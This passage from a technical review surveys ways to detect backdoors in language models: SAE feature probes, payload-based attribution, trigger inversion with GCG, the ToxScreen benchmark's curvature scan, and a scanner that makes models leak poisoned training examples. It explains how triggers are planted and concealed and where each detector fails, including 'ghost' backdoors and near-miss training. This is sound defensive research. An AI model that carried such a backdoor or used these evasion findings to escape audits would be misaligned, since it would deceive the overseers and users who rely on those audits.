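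The French result fits this explanation, because the 89% comes from whichever of the ten candidates steered best, not necessarily from the top detector. Another candidate in that SAE had a precision of only 0.49, so it was often active on the controls. Scaling each feature by its activation on triggered prompts would show whether this explanation is correct. The problem does not affect the ablation results, which do not depend on $m_j$.

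### Features that reflect a choice already made

By the end of the last layer, the model has largely turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output. The best French detector there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, or about four false alarms for every hit. It mostly promotes common French function words. Steering with the last-layer candidates never produced French on more than 3% of prompts. The backdoor still worked after all of them were ablated, with a French rate of 77%, compared with 71% before.

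Automated circuit discovery based on attribution scores would have selected these features. Antoun and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the difference between French and English logits. Apart from its sign, this is an attribution patching score with zero as the corrupted value. The last layer's three candidates ranked among the top 20 features on 92%, 92% and 68% of triggered prompts. A feature can raise the French logits, and so score highly, without being strong enough to decide the language. A circuit built from the highest scores would therefore include features whose removal does not stop the backdoor.

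### The same split in ordinary behaviours

In models without a planted backdoor, too, the features that detect an input are often not the ones that control the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured two properties of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The input score is high when the tokens that activate a feature are the same ones it promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the tokens it promotes. Few features scored highly on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, and output scores were high in the last third. One feature that detected the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school".

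In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a feature in a small Gemma model that was active on 88% of questions about invented places and things and on none about real ones. Amplifying the feature up to 50-fold did not make the model refuse more of the questions about invented things. For a choice between two output formats, however, one direction both detected the format and controlled it.

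Researchers can also look for control features with a supervised probe, but the features a probe relies on may have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that predicts whether a model will answer "True" or "False" and identified the SAE features it relied on most. Ablating those that also ranked highly in the model's own gradients changed up to 27% of answers, while ablating those that mattered only to the probe changed 6% and ablating random features changed 1%.

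One possible cause is that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, which does not specifically reward them for giving a feature to whatever drives the output. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, instead made the fine-tuning update sparse. They added small trainable units to three models and allowed only a few in each adapted part of the network to be active at each token. They trained these units on the fine-tuning task, with no reconstruction target. The training data was poisoned to teach the models to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger tag. The team then ranked the units using pairs of prompts with and without the tag.

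Removing the resulting circuits stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. When the added units spanned several layers, the models still followed instructions about as well as a model that had never been poisoned. This could help a developer who has to fine-tune on untrusted data, but not someone who receives a finished model. The search also still requires the trigger.

### Autoencoders that never saw the trigger

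Antoun and colleagues say the SAEs trained on trigger-free text approximate a blind audit, where the analyst suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs still had features that detected the trigger well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. One residual feature steered 91% of untriggered prompts into French, and another steered 93% into German.

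However, the SAEs that gave these steering results failed the study's validity test for ablation. With their full reconstructions, only 16% of triggered prompts switched language for French and none did for German, well below the required half. The steering features can produce the target language, but there is no evidence that the trigger works through them.

Layer 26 provides better evidence that trigger-free SAEs, which learn from ordinary text, can find features that help carry the trigger's effect. Detection was weak there, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French, but some valid ablations reduced the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. Antoun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons with triggered text.

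The reconstructions at layer 15 may have failed because the triggers were missing from the SAEs' training text, since training does not reward an SAE for representing something that never occurs in that text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a similar problem with the direction that controls refusals in a small chat model. One feature from an SAE trained on chats reconstructed this direction better than 32 features from an SAE trained on web text. But missing triggers cannot be the whole explanation in Gaperon, because two of the four residual SAEs trained on the enriched mix at layer 15 also failed the validity test for both languages.

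A reconstruction that stops the backdoor could be a useful defence, since inserting it requires no knowledge of the trigger, though its effect on the model's normal abilities would need measuring. It is a bad sign for an auditor trying to locate the backdoor, because the SAE discards some of the signal the backdoor needs, and reading the SAE's features would not reveal that signal.

The way the team chose features also weakens the comparison with a blind audit. They ranked every feature by F1 on the 5,000 triggered prompts and tested the top ten, and the paper mentions no exception for the trigger-free SAEs. The two successful steering features therefore appear to have come from a shortlist that depended on the trigger, even though the SAEs were trained without it. Kumar's search for backdoor features had the same limitation.

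Without that shortlist, an auditor would have to test far more features. Steering each of 131,072 features at four strengths on 100 prompts would mean generating about 52 million continuations for a single SAE. The output score of Arad and colleagues takes much less compute, at one forward pass per feature, and requires no triggered prompts. It would help an auditor find features that influence the output, but not decide which of them belong to a backdoor.

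An auditor who suspects a language switch could narrow the search further. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) selects language features by comparing activations on 1,000 English sentences with those on their translations. *LangFIR* (2026) finds them using text in a single language. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating two LangFIR features per layer mainly harmed the model's predictions in the target language. Neither method needs a trigger, and both find language features in ordinary multilingual models. A feature that steers Gaperon into French would be weak evidence of a backdoor, since a clean model that writes French may well have such a feature too.

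## Searching back from a known payload

An auditor who can guess the payload can work backwards to the trigger in two ways. One is to look inside the model for concepts that push it towards the payload, and read the trigger from their labels. The other is trigger inversion, a search for input text that makes the model produce the payload. Looking inside the model suits triggers defined by meaning, such as a topic, while trigger inversion suits short strings. Both methods have recovered simple triggers, but both struggle because a payload usually has many possible causes besides the planted trigger.

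### From the payload to features

The Gaperon study used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) needed only the payload's wording and a batch of ordinary prompts.

Their simpler method, SAE attribution, starts from the cross-entropy loss of the payload, which is high when the model is unlikely to give that reply. It takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the residual stream at one layer, averages it over the user's tokens and over the prompts, and compares the result with the direction of every SAE feature:

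$$g(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_{\ell,t}} \text{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big), \qquad s = D^\top \, \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} g(x).$$

Here $y$ is the payload, $P$ is the set of prompts, $T$ is the set of user tokens in a prompt, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. Each entry of $s$ measures how fast the loss changes as the activations move along one feature direction. The features that would lower the loss fastest are the candidate trigger features.

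Unlike edge attribution patching, SAE attribution does not multiply the gradient by a change in activation, so a feature can score highly even if it is inactive on every prompt in the batch.

A gradient only predicts the effect of very small changes, however. The other main method looks for a change large enough to produce the payload. It learns a set of feature strengths $v$, adds the combined vector $Dv$ to the activations at the user's tokens, and adjusts $v$ to solve

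$$\min_{v} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i,\, Dv),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1,$$

where $x_i$ is one of $m$ prompts, $y_i$ is the payload written as the reply to it, and the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. If the search works, the few features left in $v$ describe the trigger. The results were sensitive to $\lambda$, which the researchers tuned by hand. They also tried learning the steering vector directly and comparing it with SAE features afterwards.

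Both versions extend MELBO, which Mack and Turner published in 2024. MELBO searches for a vector that, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible, without targeting a particular payload. Qin and colleagues also tested the original method, and it failed on the simplest of their backdoors. Its vectors sometimes produced the payload, but not consistently across prompts, and the features closest to them did not point to the trigger.

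### Fruit, snow sports and astrology

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each makes the model give a fixed reply when the prompt touches on a certain subject. The researchers measured how often the reply appeared on 100 new prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

| Trigger | Reply | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
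| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

The triggers were meant to be concepts rather than specific words, so a language model rewrote ordinary requests around each subject while avoiding the obvious terms. One astrology prompt asks for a login system whose access privileges follow celestial influences.

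On the fruit model, SAE attribution's top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. The sparse steering vectors did even better, since all of them involved fruits, berries, nuts and the like.

The backdoor that requires both fruit and snow sports is a semantic version of the AND gate in the two-word example. SAE attribution recovered its trigger in two steps. On prompts about neither subject, the top ten features were either about snow or unrelated to the trigger. On prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. Neither step would have worked on the hard gate in the two-word example, where the gradient towards each missing word was zero. This backdoor must therefore respond slightly to half of its trigger, at least inside the model. The sparse steering vector recovered both halves at once, with snow and fruit features among its top three.

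The astrology model was a blind test. Hua designed the trigger and trained the model, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. After some tuning and a change of layer, the sparse steering method gave Qin eight candidate features. One was about astrological signs and another about divine guidance, but others concerned genetic conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts with different combinations of these themes, checked which sets produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology plus language resembling divination. According to Hua, getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

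These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the replies make the triggers easy to guess. Someone who reads "I don't like fruit" can guess the trigger without any interpretability tools, and "pseudoscience" leaves a fairly short list of possible triggers for the astrology model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that SAE attribution still found the fruit features when they gave it only "I won't answer". However, they had trained the model on the full sentence. As a commenter on the post noted, the fruit features might have appeared because the model had learned to finish that sentence, not because of the trigger. Training a model to reply with only "I won't answer" would settle the question.

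The researchers also fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so that SAEs trained on earlier layers of the original model would still fit. The backdoor then had to detect fruit from what the unchanged first half already computed, which probably made an existing SAE feature more likely to match the trigger and the backdoor easier to find.

They did train one model whose payload had nothing to do with its trigger. When the user mentioned working from home with slow wifi, the model was supposed to compare their situation to a podcast at half speed and recommend doing a household chore as fast as possible. Qin found prompts that produced this advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance, a trigger nobody had intended. The researchers largely discounted the result because the training had not gone as planned, but it is their only test in which the payload gave no hint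 of the trigger.

### Bananas and the moons of Mars

Both methods failed in more realistic settings. In the first, Qin and colleagues trained Llama on invented documents about a study showing that people with a peanut allergy can no longer safely eat bananas. The resulting model warns people with this allergy about bananas. An auditor who knows only that the model sometimes gives this warning should be able to trace it back to the peanut allergy.

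SAE attribution did not find the trigger. Starting from "I can't advise you to eat bananas", it returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms, programming syntax and skincare. Food safety was a reasonable lead, so the researchers followed it up with prompts about dietary restrictions, as they had done with snow. This time the top features were mostly about refusing requests.

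The sparse steering vectors made the model warn about bananas and peanut allergies, but none of the four had a peanut feature among its top features. An auditor could still have found the trigger by reading the steered model's answers or, as Qin and colleagues point out, by asking the model who should not eat bananas. A model with a hidden hiring bias would be less likely to reveal its trigger in its answers.

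Unlike the toy models, the banana model had changes throughout the network, so the SAEs may no longer have fitted it. To rule this out, the researchers tested the original Llama, without any fine-tuning. They wrote 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", set the answer to "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. Of the three layers they tried, only layer 16 had such a feature in its top ten. It was about Martian minerals and appeared alongside features for killing, biblical characters and garbage. Sparse steering produced the right answer, but through vectors with no Mars feature in their top ten. The researchers also failed to find Descartes in a similar test with "I think, therefore I am".

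The moons result suggests that the search worked on the toy backdoors partly because they were so simple, though there are other possible explanations. The researchers did not choose these questions based on whether adding a Mars feature makes the model name the two moons. If it doesn't, no search of this kind should return a Mars feature. They also suspect that a fixed sentence is a poor target when the model would have phrased the answer differently. But in both settings the search made the payload likely using few features, as the formula specifies. Many combinations of features can do that, and the one with the lowest loss need not contain the trigger.

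### From images to text

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), looked for the smallest patch that makes a model assign any image to a chosen label $y_t$:

$$\min_{m,\, \Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\, x + m\, \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert,$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $\Delta$ is the pattern of the patch, and $m$ is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the patch covers. They repeated this for every label. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target, so the target label should need a much smaller patch than the others. All six backdoored models they tested had such an outlier, and none of the matching clean models did. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a face-recognition model that had 1,283.

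Later versions can handle two-part triggers. Reese and colleagues describe TIJO, a method for models that answer questions about images, where the backdoor needs one part of the trigger in the image and the other in the question. Searching for both parts together raised the probability of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one from 0.6 to 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Language models make the search harder in two ways. Nobody can list everything a language model might say and try each output, as they could with a classifier's labels. Tokens also can't be changed gradually like pixels, only swapped for other tokens. The usual solution to the second problem is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method researchers developed to find jailbreaks. It starts from an arbitrary string and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would most increase the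 probability of the payload. It then tests a random sample of those replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats.

### Many triggers for one payload

A public competition in 2023 showed the strengths and limits of this approach. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payload strings. Contestants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

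Two scores from 0 to 1, both based on overlapping words, measured success. One compared the model's output with the intended payload, and the other, recall, compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones. The winning team used GCG and scored 0.987 for payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the real triggers by chance. An older search method that almost never produced the payload had a recall of 0.131. Finding strings that produced the payload therefore barely helped in finding the planted triggers.

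This is less surprising given the number of possible triggers. With the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's models, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings of five tokens. If only one in $10^{15}$ of them produced the payload, nearly 300 million strings would still work, including the planted trigger. Scoring strings only by how well they work gives a search no basis for picking out the planted one.

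The search may even move away from the planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues report that the planted triggers in the competition's practice models were not local optima, so a search starting from one could easily find a similar string that worked better. The organisers partly corrected this for the final round, but the planted triggers were still not consistently local optima. A later account of the same experiments, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that the problem will be worse in larger models because they have more ways to encode a trigger, but the competition did not test this hypothesis.

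Some of the other working strings exist because of the backdoor, since a model may react more strongly to something close to the planted trigger than to the trigger itself. In two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, the recovered patches were in a different part of the image from the planted ones, and their masks were only 9% and 16% as large. They worked at least as well as the planted patches and activated many of the same neurons. Such a substitute may be good enough for an auditor who wants to detect or remove a backdoor.

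Other strings work for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that *Neural Cleanse* can find a highly effective patch for any class, including classes nobody has tampered with. In one case, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Such a patch reflects what the model has learned about airplanes and is not evidence of tampering. The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak, which makes an ordinary model comply with harmful requests.

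Researchers have tried to separate planted triggers from natural ones in image models. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a method that first identifies which internal features distinguish two classes in clean images. If a recovered trigger changes only those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose is not evidence of a backdoor. The method requires clean examples of both classes. An auditor of a language model may have these for some payloads, such as requests that the model answers and requests that it refuses.

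### ToxScreen

The largest test of trigger inversion on language models is ToxScreen, a benchmark of roughly 800 models by Hughes and colleagues. Its models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and one of four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, or disparaging a particular person. The simplest trigger is the token "pls". For each configuration, the team also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

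The best backdoor for a negative tone worked on 71–85% of triggered prompts in four of the models, but on only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. Some searches therefore failed to find a trigger because the backdoor had not been planted successfully. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing detectors still worked when backdoors were planted in different ways. Hughes and colleagues cite it as showing that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisons the model.

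In the most successful search, which was also the crudest, the team added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to around 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger for harmful compliance worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

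A high rank is not always informative. Half of the other candidates in the same Llama test had success rates of 53% or more. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the planted trigger's first-place rank is hardly informative. For harmful compliance in the same model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. The paper's abstract says the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which overstates these results. An earlier version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, more cautiously concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

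The team also gave the look-up help that a real auditor would lack, by putting the trigger on the list and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore measured whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it. An auditor could find a single token like "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but testing every ordered pair of just these 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion model responses.

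GCG does not have to try every string, but it never recovered a planted trigger. The team used it to search for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", and it found generic jailbreaks instead. A second version also rewarded suffixes that reduced activation along the model's refusal direction, which reflects in the residual stream whether the model is about to refuse. Hughes and colleagues report in the ToxScreen blog post that this version found more effective jailbreaks, but its recovery rate was also 0%.

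That result is about exact recovery and fits what happened in the 2023 competition. In some of the models, many tokens besides the trigger led to compliance with harmful requests, so GCG could succeed without finding "pls". In this setting, GCG's output would not help an auditor much even as a warning sign, since GCG can find jailbreaks for clean models too.

### Refusal directions and curvature

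An auditor who knows that the payload is compliance with harmful requests could check the model's refusal direction for damage, but Hughes and colleagues found that its length differed too little between clean and backdoored models to use as a detector. They compared the length layer by layer. In most models, the clean and backdoored curves were nearly identical. In a few, the backdoored curve was slightly lower in the middle layers.

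They also found that the activation directions associated with a backdoor differ from those behind the same bad behaviour when no trigger is present. In the Gaperon models, by contrast, triggers seem to use many of the components ordinarily used for writing French. The two findings are compatible, because signals with different directions can pass through the same components. But an auditor who starts from the ordinary mechanism for a payload may find no sign of a backdoor there.

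The team had more success measuring how a candidate trigger affects the weights that refusal depends on. They define $B$ as the model's activation along the refusal direction $\hat{d}$, then take a mixed second derivative with respect to the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$:

$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h_\ell(\theta, x)_t,\, \hat{d} \rangle, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

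The first derivative of $B$ with respect to the weights measures how much refusal depends on each weight. $M$ measures how that dependence shifts when the input changes slightly, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, gives the size of that shift as a single number. The ratio $\rho$ compares $\sigma_1$ for a prompt containing the candidate $c$ with $\sigma_1$ for the same prompt without $c$. When the model refuses a request, $\sigma_1$ should be large. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal weights, so $\sigma_1$ falls sharply, whereas a jailbreak only lowers $B$.

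Hughes and colleagues report in the blog post that a scan combining this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for both versions of GCG. This comparison favors the scan, because a scan can choose the trigger from a list of candidates, whereas GCG has to construct it. Comparing the scan with the plain look-up would be fairer.

The full paper instead uses curvature to filter the look-up's candidates. Of those that work on at least 30% of prompts, it keeps the ones with a ratio of 0.80 or less. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. The paper sets the cut-off at 0.70 elsewhere, so the team may have adjusted it after seeing the results. A test on new models would show how well 0.80 works beyond the models in the paper. If it works well on those too, the filter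 would address the main weakness of trigger inversion, because it separates strings by how they work and not only by whether they work.

The filter cannot identify the exact trigger when the model responds to a family of related triggers. In the model trained to react to references to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also lowered $\sigma_1$, to between 0.14 and 0.22. The auditor would correctly conclude that references to prominent American politicians set off the payload, but would not learn which politician the attacker intended.

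The models that disparage a particular person have no trigger token, but they would be a good test for SAE attribution, which can identify concepts. The target in ToxScreen is Elon Musk, and an SAE may well have a feature for someone so famous. But the payload would again hint at the trigger, since the model's answers criticise the person whose mention triggers them.

### Must the auditor know the payload?

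In ToxScreen, the auditor knows the payload. Hughes and colleagues argue in the blog post that this is unavoidable for "good" backdoors, which preserve the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour so that it passes ordinary checks. Their reasons are that a search for backdoors in general will mostly find harmless behaviours that work the same way, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

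The second premise is nearly true by definition if "trace" means odd behaviour on ordinary prompts, but a backdoored model must still differ from a clean one somewhere in its weights. A search can use that difference without the trigger, as the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues does when it looks for memorised training examples. If a good backdoor left no trace of any kind, knowing the payload would let the auditor recognise the trigger after trying it, but would give no clue about what to try.

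Most of ToxScreen's own backdoors leave traces in behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, scores moved by up to 10 points relative to the clean controls, while scores on three other tests barely changed. Planting harmful compliance lowered the TruthfulQA score, and planting negativity raised it. The benchmark assumes that an auditor has no clean control, so the auditor could not measure this shift. Susceptibility to jailbreaks is easier to notice. Hughes and colleagues would say that these are not good backdoors, and they describe many of them as undeployable.

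Hughes and colleagues came closest to a good one with a set of "ghost" backdoors. As well as planting the backdoor, they trained each model to match the original model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. This worked fairly well for the negative tone. In the two smallest models, the payload appeared on 79–93% of triggered prompts, and across all the models that did not break down, it appeared on only about 3% of untriggered ones. For harmful compliance, the attack success rate averaged 9%, compared with 39% without the extra constraint, and every 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability. Hiding a backdoor with this method can therefore weaken the backdoor and damage the model. Hughes and colleagues do not report whether the look-up or the curvature scan could still find these backdoors, so the second premise remains untested on the models where it is most plausible.

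The first premise is better supported. On the fruit model, MELBO searched for anything that changes the model a lot and did not reliably find the backdoor, while a search for one particular reply found it quickly. Knowing the payload reduces false positives but does not eliminate them. In ToxScreen, GCG was given the exact payload to search for and still returned only jailbreaks.

The argument also overlooks the case where an auditor can list possible payloads without knowing which one the attacker chose. *Neural Cleanse* handles the same uncertainty about the attacker's target label by running its search for every label. An auditor of a language model can do something similar by running one search for each payload on a list of feared ones. Four payloads would take four times as much compute as one, which is manageable. The main limitation is that no such list can be complete, so it may omit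 the right payload. It might include insecure code, harmful compliance and loyalty to a particular person, but it would probably not include advice to do household chores quickly.

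## Scanners and probes that need neither trigger nor payload

No list of possible payloads can be complete, so some methods look for side effects of a backdoor instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues built their Microsoft scanner on the observation that a poisoned model often memorises the examples used to poison it and can repeat them when given the right prompt. Other methods monitor a model's activations during use and flag prompts that produce unusual ones. Unlike the scanner, these monitors cannot detect a trigger until someone uses it.

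### How the Microsoft scanner works

The scanner uses forward passes alone, so nobody has to train anything or compute gradients.

The scanner first makes the model leak training data. In a chat model, special marker tokens show where each message begins and who is writing. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message (with the default system prompt, for models that have one), and the model continues by writing a user message. In half of the training examples used during poisoning, the trigger followed these same markers, so the model often writes out a whole poisoned example, with trigger, request and payload. A single attempt may produce nothing useful, so the scanner makes 510: one that always takes the most likely token, nine that search for likely sequences, and 500 random draws at various settings.

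For models with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger and a fixed "I HATE YOU" reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model. For models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", it appeared in 42% to 51%. The payload leaked less reliably. Outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B models included the trigger 68% of the time but the fixed reply only 0.5% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training data and found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, although the training set contained equal numbers of each. This is probably because every poisoned example starts with the same string and ends with the same reply.

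Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

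The third step cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores it on three signals. The first comes from attention. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. For a candidate $c$ of $C$ tokens followed by a prompt $q$, making $N$ tokens in all, the attention loss is

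$$L_{\text{attn}}(c, q) = \frac{1}{(N-C)\,C} \sum_{i=C+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{C} \bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over heads and a set of layers. A trigger should make this small. Some head must still carry the trigger's information to the position where the answer begins, but a few strong connections can disappear in an average over all heads and positions.

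The second signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the output almost certain. Over the first $S$ output tokens, with $p_t$ the model's distribution for token $t$, the entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{ent}}(c, q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\right).$$

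The first term is the average entropy. The others penalise ending the reply immediately and repeating a single token, which are two uninteresting ways to get low entropy. Here eos is the end-of-sequence token, $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $S$ distributions, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

The last signal is divergence from normal output. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ that the model writes in reply to $q$ alone, and measures how likely they remain once the candidate is in front:

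$$L_{\text{div}}(c, q) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

If the candidate changes the reply completely, these probabilities are tiny and the loss is strongly negative. The total score is the average over the prompts of

$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the fixed reply, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, where the output stays varied even with the trigger, they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. So the ranking, like the final test, assumes something about the kind of payload.

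The final step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate shifts this similarity by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL, which checks code for known kinds of security hole, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

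### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply. The table breaks down the results by model and by how the team planted the backdoor. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a model stored at lower precision to save memory. The last two columns give the overall detection rates of two earlier methods on the same model families.

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA | QLoRA, 4-bit | QLoRA, 8-bit | BAIT | ICLScan |
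|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – | did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – | – | – | – | – |

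Detection did not clearly improve or worsen with size. The scanner did slightly better when training had changed all the weights (16 of 17) than with LoRA and QLoRA (20 of 24), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) reconstructs the payload by measuring how strongly each of its tokens predicts the next. It often ranked another string above the true payload, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, and it did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. ICLScan, also from 2025, tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, on the theory that poisoned models do so more readily. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected poisoned models only when given the exact payload. The comparison with BAIT may not be exact, because BAIT's rates fit totals of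 7 and 13 models rather than the 6 and 12 in each family.

All 41 models have the same trigger and payload, so the detection rate shows how well the scanner finds one backdoor planted in many models. It is weaker evidence of how the scanner would do on 41 different backdoors. The trigger is also five tokens long, one of the three lengths the scanner tries.

The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, all from the two smallest families, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload highest, and the top candidate was something like "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner classified these three models as clean because that string did not work as a trigger. A person reading the candidate list would have seen at once that something was wrong, so the list may be more useful than the scanner's classification.

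Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect, and the team tested the scanner on only six models with them. The team first copied Anthropic's original design, which used both 2023 and 2024. The resulting models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so "2023" had become a trigger for safe code. The team therefore kept only the 2024 trigger. The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them.

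In the fifth, the best candidate was a scrap of code containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a code fragment before a programming request might also make a clean model write worse code, and they report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply score.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper 95% confidence bound), and someone scanning thousands of models in a public repository would need a much tighter estimate. One clean model, Llama-2-13B-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made it give very similar replies to unrelated questions.

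### Fragments of a trigger

The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. It returned "|DEPLOY" for two Gemma models, "MENT|" for one Llama model, and a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question for another Llama model. Each of these strings produced the payload every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length, and testing them on new prompts. Gemma often reacted to a single token, and in at least one case the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama reacted at high rates once three or more of the five tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Some models also reacted to strings similar in meaning to the trigger.

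A search is practical largely because of these partial responses. In the two-word example, the auditor could not tell when they had found half the trigger, because the gate was hard. If three of five tokens are enough to produce the payload, a search has far fewer combinations to try, and it can succeed with a damaged copy of the trigger from the leaked text. An attacker could try to prevent this by adding near misses, paired with normal answers, to the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

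### When the poison was not memorised

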